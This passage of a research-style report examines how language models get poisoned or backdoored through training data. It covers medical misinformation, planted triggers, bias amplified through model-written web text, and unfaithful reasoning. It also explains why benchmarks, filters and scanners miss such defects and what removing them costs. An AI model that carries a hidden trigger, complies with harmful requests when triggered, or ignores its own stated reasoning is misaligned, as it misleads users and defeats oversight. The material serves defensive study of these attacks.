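The order of training was also unusual, because all four models had already been through post-training before they were trained on the posts. Some of the loss is therefore probably damage to an assistant's habits, such as following instructions. The junk-trained Llama's score on long documents rose from 29.6 to about 71 after instruction tuning on the 5,000 examples. But on the science questions, instruction tuning slightly widened the gap between junk and control, from 5.2 points to 7.1 without step-by-step prompting, so damage to these habits doesn't explain all of the loss.

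A direct test would be to pretrain two small base models from scratch and then give both the same full post-training. The pretraining data for one model would include a realistic share of short, popular posts, and the data for the other would have different text in their place.

### Worked solutions with faulty steps

A model can also write out its reasoning and then ignore it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained very small transformers on two million arithmetic problems, each with one intermediate step. Results wrap around at 97, as hours do at 12, so one example is

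2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The team then added errors by replacing the 18 with a random number in some examples and changing the 2 or the 9 in others. The final answer always stayed correct for the original problem.

Suppose 10% of the steps are wrong but only 1% of the questions are. A model that calculates the answer from the written step will be right about 90% of the time, and one that calculates it from the question about 99%, so ignoring the step gives a lower training loss. The models first learned to use the step and reached about 90% accuracy. Later in training they switched to the question and reached about 99%. By then, replacing the step with a random number barely affected the answer.

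When the team reversed the error rates, the model kept using the step. A low rate of faulty steps didn't cause a switch even where ignoring the steps would have been slightly more accurate, probably because one operation is easier to learn than two. When the questions needed three operations, the models kept using the step at higher error rates than before. Models trained on different random samples of the same kind of data switched at different times, and some ended up reasoning differently, so the noise isn't the only influence.

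These results can't explain the damage to Llama, because posts on Twitter/X rarely contain worked solutions. Llama also failed in a different way, by leaving out its reasoning. A model that writes correct steps but doesn't use them would pass a check for missing steps, but it can be caught by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

The study points to a possible weakness in filters for mathematical text. A filter that checks only the final answer would accept a solution with careless working and an answer copied from the back of the book, and enough such solutions might teach a model to disregard its own working. Wang and colleagues have not tested this on a full-sized language model.

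### How a model's text returns to the corpus

Machine-written text is now common enough to affect new corpora. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that the share of web pages containing some of it rose from near zero before 2022 to nearly 25% by August 2026. The estimate uses a sample of more than 5 million pages and corrects for errors in the detection tools. The share of words that are machine-written is probably lower, since a page counts even if a person wrote most of it. Machine-written text was less common on government and university sites, and most common on pages at the edges of the web's network of links.

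If a biased model writes some of these pages, a later model can learn the bias from them. *On the Amplification of Linguistic Bias through Unintentional Self-reinforcement Learning* (2023) described this loop early on. The paper is mainly about habits of vocabulary and tone, but the same loop could strengthen a stereotype.

Copying alone doesn't make a bias grow. Suppose a model makes 90% of the nurses in its biographies women. If the next model learns that share exactly, the figure will on average stay at 90%. Something has to tilt the text further, and one common cause is temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest words. At a temperature T below 1, likely words become likelier still:

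new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

At a temperature of 0.9, odds of 9 to 1 become about 11.5 to 1, which raises the share of women from 90% to 92%. If each new model learns the previous model's share exactly and writes at the same temperature, the share reaches about 97.6% after five rounds. Real models make many linked choices, so this only illustrates how a small skew can build up.

### Five rounds of biographies

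Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested the loop with Qwen2.5-0.5B. They first trained the model on 27,752 human-written biographies, split equally among 28 professions. In the main version, they then gave the model the first 30 tokens of each biography and had it write the rest at a temperature of 0.9, so about half of each new biography was still human text. They trained the model on these new biographies and repeated the process for five rounds.

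In the bias test, the model read biographies of real people and chose between the right profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, the gap is the model's accuracy for men minus its accuracy for women. The overall gap is the square root of the average squared gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. The table includes a second version of the test, in which the model wrote whole biographies after reading three human examples.

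| Round | Overall gap, finishing human openings | Gap for nurses, finishing human openings | Overall gap, writing whole biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.18 | −8.75 | 13.18 |
| 1 | 15.84 | −7.01 | 16.36 |
| 2 | 15.37 | −8.29 | 18.82 |
| 3 | 15.90 | −15.64 | 15.64 |
| 4 | 20.37 | −25.43 | 13.93 |
| 5 | 19.38 | −42.75 | 13.45 |

By the fifth round of the main version, the model recognised male nurses 42.75 points less often than female nurses. The overall gap stayed at about 11 to 13 in a model that kept training on the human biographies, so the machine-written text probably caused the gap to grow. The overall gap also grew, to 17.92, when the team restarted each round from an earlier model, so the bias can pass through the text alone.

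The figures for single professions are very noisy, however. In the version with restarts, the gap for nurses was −49.38 in the fourth round and −11.71 in the fifth. In the main version, the gap for interior designers reached −49.25 and then shrank to −20.68, smaller than it was before any machine-written text was used. The overall gap is more reliable, though it comes from one small model and one set of biographies.

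Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before a model's general ability visibly declines, so developers may not notice it. The first round supports this, since the overall gap rose by 2.7 points while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly moved. But the gap grew most in the fourth round, when the MMLU score had already dropped from 42.1 to 33.8. Proskurina and colleagues also point out that the model kept getting better at predicting its training text, but that text was increasingly the model's own output, which would make it easier to predict regardless of quality.

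When the model wrote whole biographies, the overall gap between men and women rose and then fell back almost to where it started. It probably fell because the model was guessing more, which limits how differently it can treat them, and not because the model recovered. Its MMLU score ended at 24.6, about what guessing would give, and its accuracy at choosing professions fell from 80% to 72%.

The original association between nurses and women is true of the test data, where women wrote or featured in about 91% of nurses' biographies. The fault is that gender increasingly outweighs the other evidence in a man's biography. However, the measure compares different people, whose biographies may differ in other ways. Changing only the names and pronouns in each biography would make it a strict paired test and separate the effect of gender from those differences.

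The web also differs from this experiment because each round discarded the previous training text, whereas human-written pages stay online and developers can keep using them. Earlier work that Proskurina and colleagues cite found that keeping enough human text can prevent or reduce the general decline in quality, but it doesn't show how much human text would stop a bias from growing.

A planted preference might spread by the same route. If a popular assistant favours one printer maker, people will publish some of its answers, and later models may train on them. The smaller model in CrowdStrike's test, which trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, may be an example, although that training was deliberate. An investigator who searched a later model's corpus for the attacker's pages might find none, because the preference would have come from thousands of ordinary answers that the attacker didn't write.

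## Why tests miss the defect: medical misinformation and hidden triggers

A model can absorb false medical claims without scoring lower on medical tests. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced a tiny share of The Pile, a public pretraining corpus, with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. The poisoned models gave more harmful answers but matched clean models on the benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical models.

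### Two thousand false articles

A language model wrote the false articles, which made them cheap to produce. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the team generated 150,000 of them within 24 hours. The Pile already contains a lot of sound medical text, including papers from the research database PubMed, so models trained on the false articles also learned from accurate ones.

At the lowest dose, the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. Harmful content rose by 4.8%. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica report, reports that more than 7% of answers were harmful at this dose and more than 10% at ten times the dose.

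The 4.8% is probably a rise in percentage points, from a little over 2% to a little over 7%. If it were a relative rise, the clean model would have given harmful answers nearly 7% of the time, and the team would have needed almost 100,000 answers from each model to detect the difference reliably.

The team estimated that the same attack on the largest Llama 2 model, which trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This estimate assumes that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues' results contradict that assumption for rare triggers, but it may be about right for a common subject such as vaccines.

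According to Kowatek, the team put the misinformation in parts of web pages that a browser does not display, so visitors may not notice it. A crawler that collects the page's code could still pick it up.

### Why the benchmark scores stayed the same

Planted text usually concerns only a small part of the field a benchmark covers. Suppose a medical benchmark has 1,000 questions, ten of them about vaccines, and the poison spoils the answers to 5% of those ten. The model loses half a question on average, or 0.05 percentage points. If it normally gets about half the questions right, the score's margin of error is about 3 points either way, so nobody would notice the drop.

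The multiple-choice format may also hide some of the damage, because the model only has to recognise the right answer among the options. When a patient asks about side effects, the model has to write the answer itself.

A tester who knew to check vaccines would need only about 300 answers on the subject from the poisoned model and 300 from a clean one to detect a rise from 2.2% to 7% four times out of five. The hard part is knowing which subject to test and having a clean model for comparison.

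### Checking the answers against known facts

Alber and colleagues also built a check that doesn't require knowing what the attacker planted. It uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships between medical concepts, such as which drugs treat which diseases. The check flags any relationship in a model's answer that it can't confirm in the graph.

It caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall, the share of harmful passages that the check catches, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct:

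F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With recall at 0.919 and F1 at 0.857, precision comes to about 0.80, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm.

Precision would be lower in normal use, because it depends on how common harmful answers are. If half of the test passages were harmful, the figures imply that the check wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates on a model that gives harmful answers 7% of the time, fewer than a quarter of the flagged answers would be harmful. A hospital might accept that if the check only sent flagged answers to a doctor, but not if it blocked them.

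The check is still a useful defence in medicine, where many facts are agreed. It would help little against a planted preference for one printer maker, and it may flag true findings that are too new to be in the graph. It also examines only the answers, so it doesn't show whether a false answer came from poisoning or an ordinary mistake.

### Random tests and rare defects

Without such a reference, a tester can ask a model many questions and look for strange answers. If a share r of prompts shows the defect and the tester tries n prompts at random, the chance of missing it every time is

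(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

For a defect in one prompt out of 100,000, 10,000 tests give e^(−0.1), or about 90%.

| Prompts that show the defect | Chance that 10,000 tests all miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | About 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | About 3 million |

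Someone also has to recognise the defect. If a grader notices it only half of the time, the chance of missing it rises from 90% to 95%. A defect this rare can still affect many people. If an assistant handled 100 million prompts a day, a one-in-100,000 defect would appear about 1,000 times a day.

A backdoor with an artificial trigger is usually set off even more rarely, though inexact versions of the trigger can also work. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, and in some models a single token is. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative words the attacker had never used could also produce harmful answers. If this made the triggering prompts ten times as common, the chance of missing a one-in-100,000 defect with 10,000 tests would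 fall from 90% to 37%. These variants don't help much if they are also too rare to come up in testing.

### Filters and the base rate

Developers could look for the planted text instead. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, 250 of them planted, and a filter catches 90% of the planted ones while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It flags 225 planted documents and about a million ordinary ones:

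1,000,225 / 225 ≈ 4,400

About one in 4,400 flagged documents is planted. Reading all the flagged ones at a minute each would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

A second filter with the same error rates would cut the flagged documents to about 1,200, one in six of them planted, but only if its errors were independent of the first filter's. Two filters that both react to odd-looking text would mostly flag the same legitimate pages.

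The developer could, however, delete the flagged documents without reading them. That would remove only 0.1% of the corpus and leave 25 planted documents, well below the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' models. The false alarms therefore matter mainly to someone who wants to find out whether an attack took place. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant 2,500 documents and have 250 left.

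The filter in this example is also much better than any a developer is likely to have. To build a filter that catches 90% of planted text, a developer needs some idea of what that text looks like. The web filters that Graf and colleagues tested were built without that knowledge, and language models did poorly at judging Poison Fountain's output.

### Where a biased answer came from

Finding a bias doesn't reveal its source. The model may have learned it in pretraining or post-training, the company running the assistant may have put it in the instructions, or it may have come from a web page the assistant had just read. CrowdStrike couldn't determine which of several possible causes produced its DeepSeek results, even though it had the model's parameters.

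An investigator with enough access could remove the possible sources one at a time. The made-up figures below are for an assistant that people ask to choose between HP and Epson printers.

| Version tested | Chooses HP |
|---|---|
| The full assistant | 80% |
| With live search switched off | 70% |
| With the company's instructions also removed | 62% |
| The base model, before post-training | 60% |
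| A base model trained without the planted text | 57% |

Here live search accounts for 10 of the 30 points above an even split, the instructions for 8, the planted text for 3 and post-training for 2. The remaining 7 come from whatever else is in the corpus, which may include honest reviews. Someone who found HP advertisements in the corpus and looked no further would blame the planted text for all 30 points.

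Real results would be messier because the sources can interact. A model that already leans towards HP may give more weight to search results that favour HP, so the points assigned to each source can depend on the order of removal. A base model also needs a different style of prompt, which could change the result. The last version is the hardest to obtain because it requires the corpus and the money to retrain on it. A customer of a closed assistant can usually test only the first version, and sometimes the second.

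### Paired tests

A paired test can catch a bias that benchmarks miss, but the tester has to guess which detail to vary. With GPT-3.5, varying the dialect revealed a prejudice that naming a race did not.

Smaller effects take many more questions to detect. Asking a poisoned and a clean model about 100 independent questions each would usually reveal the 19-point shift in Graf and colleagues' largest base model. Detecting the 2.6-point shift left after fine-tuning would take nearly 6,000 each. Asking both models the same questions would reduce these numbers somewhat. Post-training can therefore make a planted preference harder to find without completely removing it.

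### Records and tracing

A developer who has the corpus can also work backwards from an answer by searching the training text for phrases from it or for statements of the same claim. Waight and colleagues' search for Chinese state news shows that this is feasible in a large corpus.

Searching for matching words works best for copied text. It fails when the model invents a detail to fit the claim, as the poisoned model probably did with the area of Texas. The investigator then has to search for the claim in any wording, which finds more relevant pages but also more harmless ones. Even a match doesn't prove that the text caused the answer, because the model may have learned the same thing from other pages.

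Data provenance, a record of where each document came from and what a developer did to it, can reveal problems that don't show in the document's text. For example, only the crawler's record of addresses identified Poison Fountain's documents in Common Crawl. A developer with good records could also remove everything from a suspect source at once, or check whether a bias appeared only after that source entered the corpus.

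Tracking provenance works less well once text has spread to other sites, as Chinese state news has. The calls for better provenance that Alber and colleagues point to seem sensible, but the evidence for its benefits still comes from individual cases. Nobody has shown how much sooner a developer with full records would find an attack.

### Scanners that look inside the model

When the training text isn't available, as with most models that people download, the only evidence is the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe the Microsoft scanner, which tries to find a backdoor's trigger without knowing the trigger or what it does. It works in stages:

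- It prompts the model with the markers that its chat format uses to separate turns. Poisoned models tend to respond with memorised text, including pieces of the poisoned examples.
- It looks in that text for suspicious strings.
- It tests how each string affects the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and makes its next words much more certain.
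- It returns a ranked list of possible triggers.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models.

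This is a strong result for a method that starts with so little information, but thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true rate were 20%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. False alarms may do little harm here, since a tester can put the suspected trigger in a prompt and see what happens.

It is less clear how well the scanner would find poison from pretraining. Its tests used backdoors that the team had added by fine-tuning, and fine-tuning may leave a stronger memory than a few hundred documents scattered through a huge corpus. The scanner would also have difficulty with the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, because that backdoor makes the next words less predictable, while the scanner looks for triggers that make them more predictable. Planted misinformation has no trigger for the scanner to recover. The scanner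 also needs the model's files, so a customer can't use it on a closed model.

Even some fine-tuned backdoors leave little for the scanner to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for leaked poison in one of their own backdoored models, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor.

One proposed method doesn't rely on memorised text. It takes a public model that is assumed to be clean and trains it to copy the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy should then behave like the suspect, except for behaviour that those prompts don't bring out. The method then runs both models on a broad set of test prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models' activations differ. In one example, the trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and related prompts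 moved up the ranking even without the exact trigger.

The team scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the most relevant groups of prompts come first. On eight backdoors, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest score was for a backdoor with an artificial trigger, which probably resembles few ordinary prompts. The scores may be a little high because the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. A language model wrote most of the 518 groups without knowing about the backdoors.

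This method could help with attribution, and Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that political censorship in Qwen2.5 came from post-training, not pretraining. But it needs a clean model for comparison. If both models trained on the same poisoned web pages, both may have learned the planted claim, and their activations might not differ.

### How far a known trigger makes the job easier

Detection looks much more successful when the researchers already know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to switch to French or German after fixed trigger strings. Patterns in the activations separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But some of these patterns only reflected the presence of the trigger and did not control the change of language.

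An auditor usually lacks that information, and a backdoor may leave no visible sign until it is triggered. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in backdoored BERT models, an older type of language model, attention looked normal until the input contained a trigger. Examining such a model on ordinary prompts would therefore not reveal the abnormal attention.

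*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic version of the problem, in which the defender knows what bad behaviour to look for but not the trigger. The study fine-tuned roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Three methods that use the model's gradients to search for a string that causes the bad behaviour never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found general jailbreaks, strings that make a model drop its safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor.

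A simple search did much better. The team tried the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens on about 150 prompts each, then ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. This recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the team had put the trigger among the candidates, which a real defender can't do.

A defender could test each token in a model's vocabulary as a possible trigger. The larger K2-Horizon models have 250,624 tokens, so testing each with 150 prompts would require about 38 million answers, which is a lot of computation but possible. Testing every two-token trigger is unrealistic because there are about 63 billion ordered pairs. Partial triggers could make the search easier for some backdoors.

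A trigger can also be a topic or a fact about the world instead of a string. Qin, Hua and colleagues experimented with such triggers, and their tools identified the triggers of simple backdoors from the bad behaviour alone but failed in more realistic settings. One type of model in *ToxScreen* wrote negatively about a famous person whenever that person was mentioned. This is close to a planted belief, and an auditor who suspected the right name could detect the bias with a paired test.

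Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They also noticed that some poisoned models became easy to jailbreak in general, so an unusually high jailbreak rate may be a useful sign of poisoning even if nobody recovers the trigger.

### PermaFrost and "logic landmines"

Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Pretraining Seeding(SPS) for planting Logic Landmines During LLM Training*, warn about poison that would be even harder to find. In their scenario, called PermaFrost, an attacker spreads many small passages across obscure websites. One example is the claim that concentrated power has sometimes resolved democratic deadlock. Each passage would look harmless, but together they might teach a model a slanted way of reasoning.

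In the much simpler experiment, the team fine-tuned six existing assistants on harmful requests, teaching them to comply if the prompt contained an artificial trigger string and refuse otherwise. Fine-tuning served as a controlled stand-in for pretraining. The team did not post passages on websites or test whether such passages would survive filtering. They acknowledge that they did not reproduce the attack on web data, and describe the work as a diagnostic study of a plausible threat.

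The results are also weak evidence that the trigger worked. The team ran 33 prompts through each model with and without the trigger. The counts below were calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Model | Trigger turned a refusal into compliance | Trigger turned compliance into a refusal | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7 | 5 | 21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 9 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 9 | 17 |
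| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 5 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 4 | 5 | 24 |
| Phi-4 | 8 | 6 | 19 |
| Total | 40 | 39 | 119 |

With the trigger, 40 answers changed from refusal to compliance, as intended, and 39 changed from compliance to refusal. The models complied 101 times out of 198 without the trigger and 102 times with it. The team generated answers with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and compliance the next, which alone could produce changes in both directions. Running each prompt twice without the trigger would show how many changes to expect by chance.

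The models complied with about half of the prompts that lacked the trigger, which an ordinary safety test should catch, although the paper describes the backdoor as hidden from standard tests. The experiment also does not measure persistence, which the paper claims, because the fine-tuning that planted the trigger was the last stage of training. One possible reason for the trigger's weak effect is that it came at the start of every training prompt but at a random position in the tests.

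Kumar and colleagues put more weight on what happens inside the models. Their main measure, thermodynamic length, tracks how much the model's prediction changes from one layer of the network to the next. If p and q are the probabilities that two neighbouring layers give to each token, the distance between them is

d = 2 arccos( Σ √(p × q) )

The measure is zero when the two layers agree exactly and π when they have no likely tokens in common. According to the paper, when the model refuses, the values start high in the early layers and then drop sharply (a "decision valley"), while the curve is smoother when the model complies with the trigger.

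We may learn something from this about how models refuse, but it isn't yet a way to detect poison. When the trigger led to a refusal, the valley appeared in the triggered run, and the paper concludes that the valley is a feature of refusal, not of the trigger. The average differences between runs with and without the trigger were also small compared with the variation between prompts. An auditor would still need to find the trigger before seeing its effect.

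Researchers could test the "logic landmine" idea fairly by planting the slanted passages in the pretraining text of one small model and leaving them out for an otherwise identical one. They could then ask both models when it is acceptable to suspend elections, changing only the country or the party in power. If the poisoned model applied its standard unevenly and the clean one did not, that would be evidence that the passages had planted selective logic.

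## What it takes to remove the defect

A developer who finds planted text in a corpus can delete it in minutes, but by then the model has learned from it. The remedies range from post-training, which most models go through anyway, to training the whole model again. Their cost depends mostly on how much extra training they need. A standard estimate of the computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

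For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and training uses about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

To convert operations into dollars, we need a chip's speed and hourly rental price. Zhang and colleagues used Nvidia A100 chips at about 35% of their maximum speed, which is about 312 trillion operations a second, so one chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour. The dollar figures below assume $2 per chip-hour, a round number for illustration, since rental prices vary a lot and change quickly.

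### Ordinary post-training

One of Zhang and colleagues' backdoors was meant to switch off a model's safety training. In the planted conversations, a user made a harmful request followed by a trigger, and the assistant complied. The team then post-trained the models as usual and sent them harmful requests with the trigger. Using a safety classifier, they found no consistent sign that the poisoned models were less safe than clean ones.

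The team concludes that ordinary safety training overwrote the backdoor, though the trigger still often made the output incoherent. When the team asked how to get a doctor to prescribe opioids illegally, the clean model deferred to professionals, while the poisoned one rambled about fake orders. The models may also have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly, in which case safety training had less to remove than it appears.

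The gibberish backdoor was much more persistent. After both stages of post-training, some models with a poison rate of 0.1% still produced gibberish for nearly every prompt containing the trigger. A rate of 0.01% was about as effective, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, or a million tokens out of 100 billion.

The content of the post-training probably explains much of this difference. Safety training is full of harmful requests followed by refusals, so it trains directly against a backdoor that makes a model comply with such requests. Ordinary post-training has no examples of how to respond to a string that no user would type.

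Souly and colleagues tested post-training that opposed the planted behaviour. Their poisoned Pythia model switched from English to German after a trigger, so they fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples of answering German questions in English. The attack then almost never worked, whether or not the model had first had general instruction tuning. With a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor but did not eliminate it. A developer could do this without knowing the trigger, but would have to know that the model was wrongly switching to German.

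In earlier work, backdoors added after pretraining survived safety training, the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' safety result. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed that behaviour planted in pretraining can also survive the clean training that turns a model into an agent. Developers therefore can't rely on post-training to remove planted behaviour, though it sometimes does, as with most of the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' models.

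### Editing single facts

A developer can correct a false claim by changing the parameters that produce it. This takes very little computation, but the developer must know the exact claim and the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues planted about 100 comparisons, so repairing one of their models this way would take about 100 edits.

Editing a claim also often fails to correct other claims that depend on it, as the tests described earlier showed. Suppose a developer corrects the claim that California is larger than Texas. The model may then rank Texas first but still wrongly give its area as 121,500 square miles, because the developer didn't edit that figure.

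An edit should therefore work best on a claim that has barely affected the model's other outputs, such as one the model learned from a single repeated sentence. If varied documents have changed the model's recipes, code and estimates too, one edit will probably leave many of those changes in place. Editing is also the wrong tool for a gibberish backdoor, which contains no false fact to correct.

### Unlearning

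Machine unlearning changes a trained model, without retraining it, so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods under generous conditions, giving each one every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. No method removed every kind of poison.

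Results depended heavily on the attack. One method, which continues training on the clean examples, did well against poison that lowered an image classifier's general accuracy. It raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% after retraining. But it usually failed against poison that made the classifier mislabel particular images.

Another method, gradient ascent, reverses the training steps on the poisoned examples. It helped the image classifier with the targeted poison, but it reduced the classifier to guessing when the poison was designed to lower accuracy. It did not produce a similar improvement in GPT-2, the only language model in the study.

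Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, tested on simple regression models. Poisoned examples moved the model further than random clean examples did, so undoing them takes more training. The change needed to undo the poison was also nearly at right angles to the changes that clean examples produce. If this is also true of large models, training on clean text will mostly change other things and leave the poison's effect in place.

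The paper's title is broader than its evidence on language models. The team poisoned the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model while fine-tuning it to judge film reviews, so the result may not apply to text planted in pretraining. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success varied widely with the type of attack, but it too tested image classifiers.

More recent work on language models has a narrower goal. It doesn't try to erase every trace of the planted text, only to make the model ignore the trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, mostly through continual pretraining. Each had its own trigger of three unusual words. The backdoors made a model do one of the following:

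- switch to French or German;
- write about something positive or negative;
- write a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE";
- write entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case.

To remove a backdoor, the team inserted its trigger into ordinary web text and kept the original continuation. Twenty batches of training were enough to suppress the target, with the trigger in only 1% of the examples, or about 200. For the 8-billion-parameter models, this would take about 10 chip-hours, or $20.

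Unlearning one backdoor sometimes suppressed others. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also stopped the switch to French. Training on twenty batches of clean text without any trigger had no such effect, so additional training alone did not explain the suppression. The fixed sentences, however, almost always still appeared after the team had unlearned other kinds of backdoor.

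This suggests a defence against backdoors that a developer doesn't know about. The developer could plant a harmless backdoor, unlearn it, and hope that the attacker's disappears too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments with this approach on fine-tuned agents. Planting the known backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and unlearning it then removed almost all of the rest.

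Several backdoors planted together were harder to displace, and planting the known backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Unlearning one known member of a group removed 52 of the 60 others, or 87%. That's a good result for a method that takes so little work, but a developer wouldn't know whether the attacker's backdoor was among the eight that remained.

A real attack might also be harder to remove than the backdoors tested. Most of Bouger and colleagues' backdoors entered a model at the same time and had similar triggers, which may have made them easier to remove together. They did find some transfer between backdoors planted at different stages of training, in models whose developers had deliberately put language-switching triggers into the original pretraining data. An attacker who expected this defence could use a fixed sentence as the trigger, since fixed sentences resisted removal.

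The trigger might also come from the poisoned model itself. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes training a model to output its own trigger, then using that trigger for unlearning. On five poisoned models, this cut the attack's success rate to between 0% and 5.1%. When the triggers came from models given only a form of supervised fine-tuning, the rate stayed between 39% and 100%. Unlearning may therefore achieve little with only a rough guess at the trigger.

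None of these trigger-based methods would directly remove a planted belief, because a planted belief has no trigger for the model to ignore. A developer would have to train the model against the claim itself.

### Further clean pretraining

Continuing to pretrain on clean text requires no knowledge of the poison, but it works slowly. Souly and colleagues waited until a trigger almost always made their Pythia model switch to German, then trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more batches, which weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. Training on 1,700 batches, or about 3.6 billion tokens, would take roughly 375 chip-hours and cost about $750.

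How quickly the backdoor faded during clean training depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues varied how often a batch contained poison and how much of the batch was poisoned. All three mixtures had produced an almost perfect backdoor, but the backdoors faded differently. One weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 batches. The team draws no rule from so few mixtures, but the results mean that a developer can't predict how much clean training is enough from how well the backdoor currently works.

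In another run, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training. At that pace, if the first 100 batches lowered the rate by ten points, the next ten points would take 900 more batches, and the ten after that would take another 9,000. Strings that resemble the trigger stop working much sooner than the trigger itself, so clean training may make a backdoor harder to find well before removing it.

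A planted belief should be easier to weaken, because clean text often mentions the same subject. The earlier tally gives a rough idea of how much clean text this takes. There, 400 planted documents raised Y's share from 10% to 36%. If new text has the original 90-to-10 split, the phrase must appear another 16,600 times to bring Y's share down to 12%, and it never quite returns to 10%.

Documents written to correct the claim would be more efficient. In the same example, 3,600 documents that each give X would restore the original shares exactly. Fewer might be enough, because a real network tends to give more weight to recent text. Slocum and colleagues' cheap method of generating false documents could presumably produce true ones too. But Jose and Stastny found that documents don't reliably replace old associations.

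Training on more text can also cause new harm. Xing and colleagues only partly repaired the damage from training on junk posts. A developer should compare the repaired model with a clean one that has had the same extra training.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. If the poisoned documents appeared late in training, developers can return to a checkpoint saved before then and continue with clean text. To do this, they need a record of when training used each document and a list of the planted documents to remove from the remaining data.

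Developers can sometimes avoid much of the retraining if the poison was confined to one stage. For example, if only the mid-training text of the largest K2-Horizon model contained poison, its developers could return to the end of pretraining and repeat about 11% of the work.

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint helps much less when the poison is scattered through the corpus. If 250 planted documents are in random positions, the first appears on average only 0.4% of the way through training, so going back to a checkpoint from before any of them appeared means repeating almost all of the training.

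A later checkpoint might still be good enough. In Souly and colleagues' largest models, the backdoor appeared only after about 100 to 125 planted documents, which is 40% to 50% of the way through training when the corpus contains 250. A developer could restart at the 40% point and save 40% of the training cost, but this would be risky. The model would already have trained on about 100 planted documents, so another 25 that the developer had missed might be enough to produce the backdoor.

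Souly and colleagues could resume Pythia's training partway through because its developers had published the checkpoints, the training code and the saved state of the training program. Someone who downloads only a finished model usually can't do this.

### Training again from scratch

A model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens, the largest that Souly and colleagues used, needs

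6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

The table compares retraining this model with remedies that require less training. The comparison assumes that each remedy would need as much text as in the examples above, although the experiments on unlearning and clean pretraining used smaller models.

| Remedy | Further training tokens | A100 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
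| Unlearning one known trigger | 84 million | 17 | $33 |
| 1,700 batches of clean pretraining | 3.6 billion | 700 | $1,400 |
| Restarting 40% of the way through | 156 billion | 31,000 | $62,000 |
| Retraining from scratch | 260 billion | 52,000 | $103,000 |

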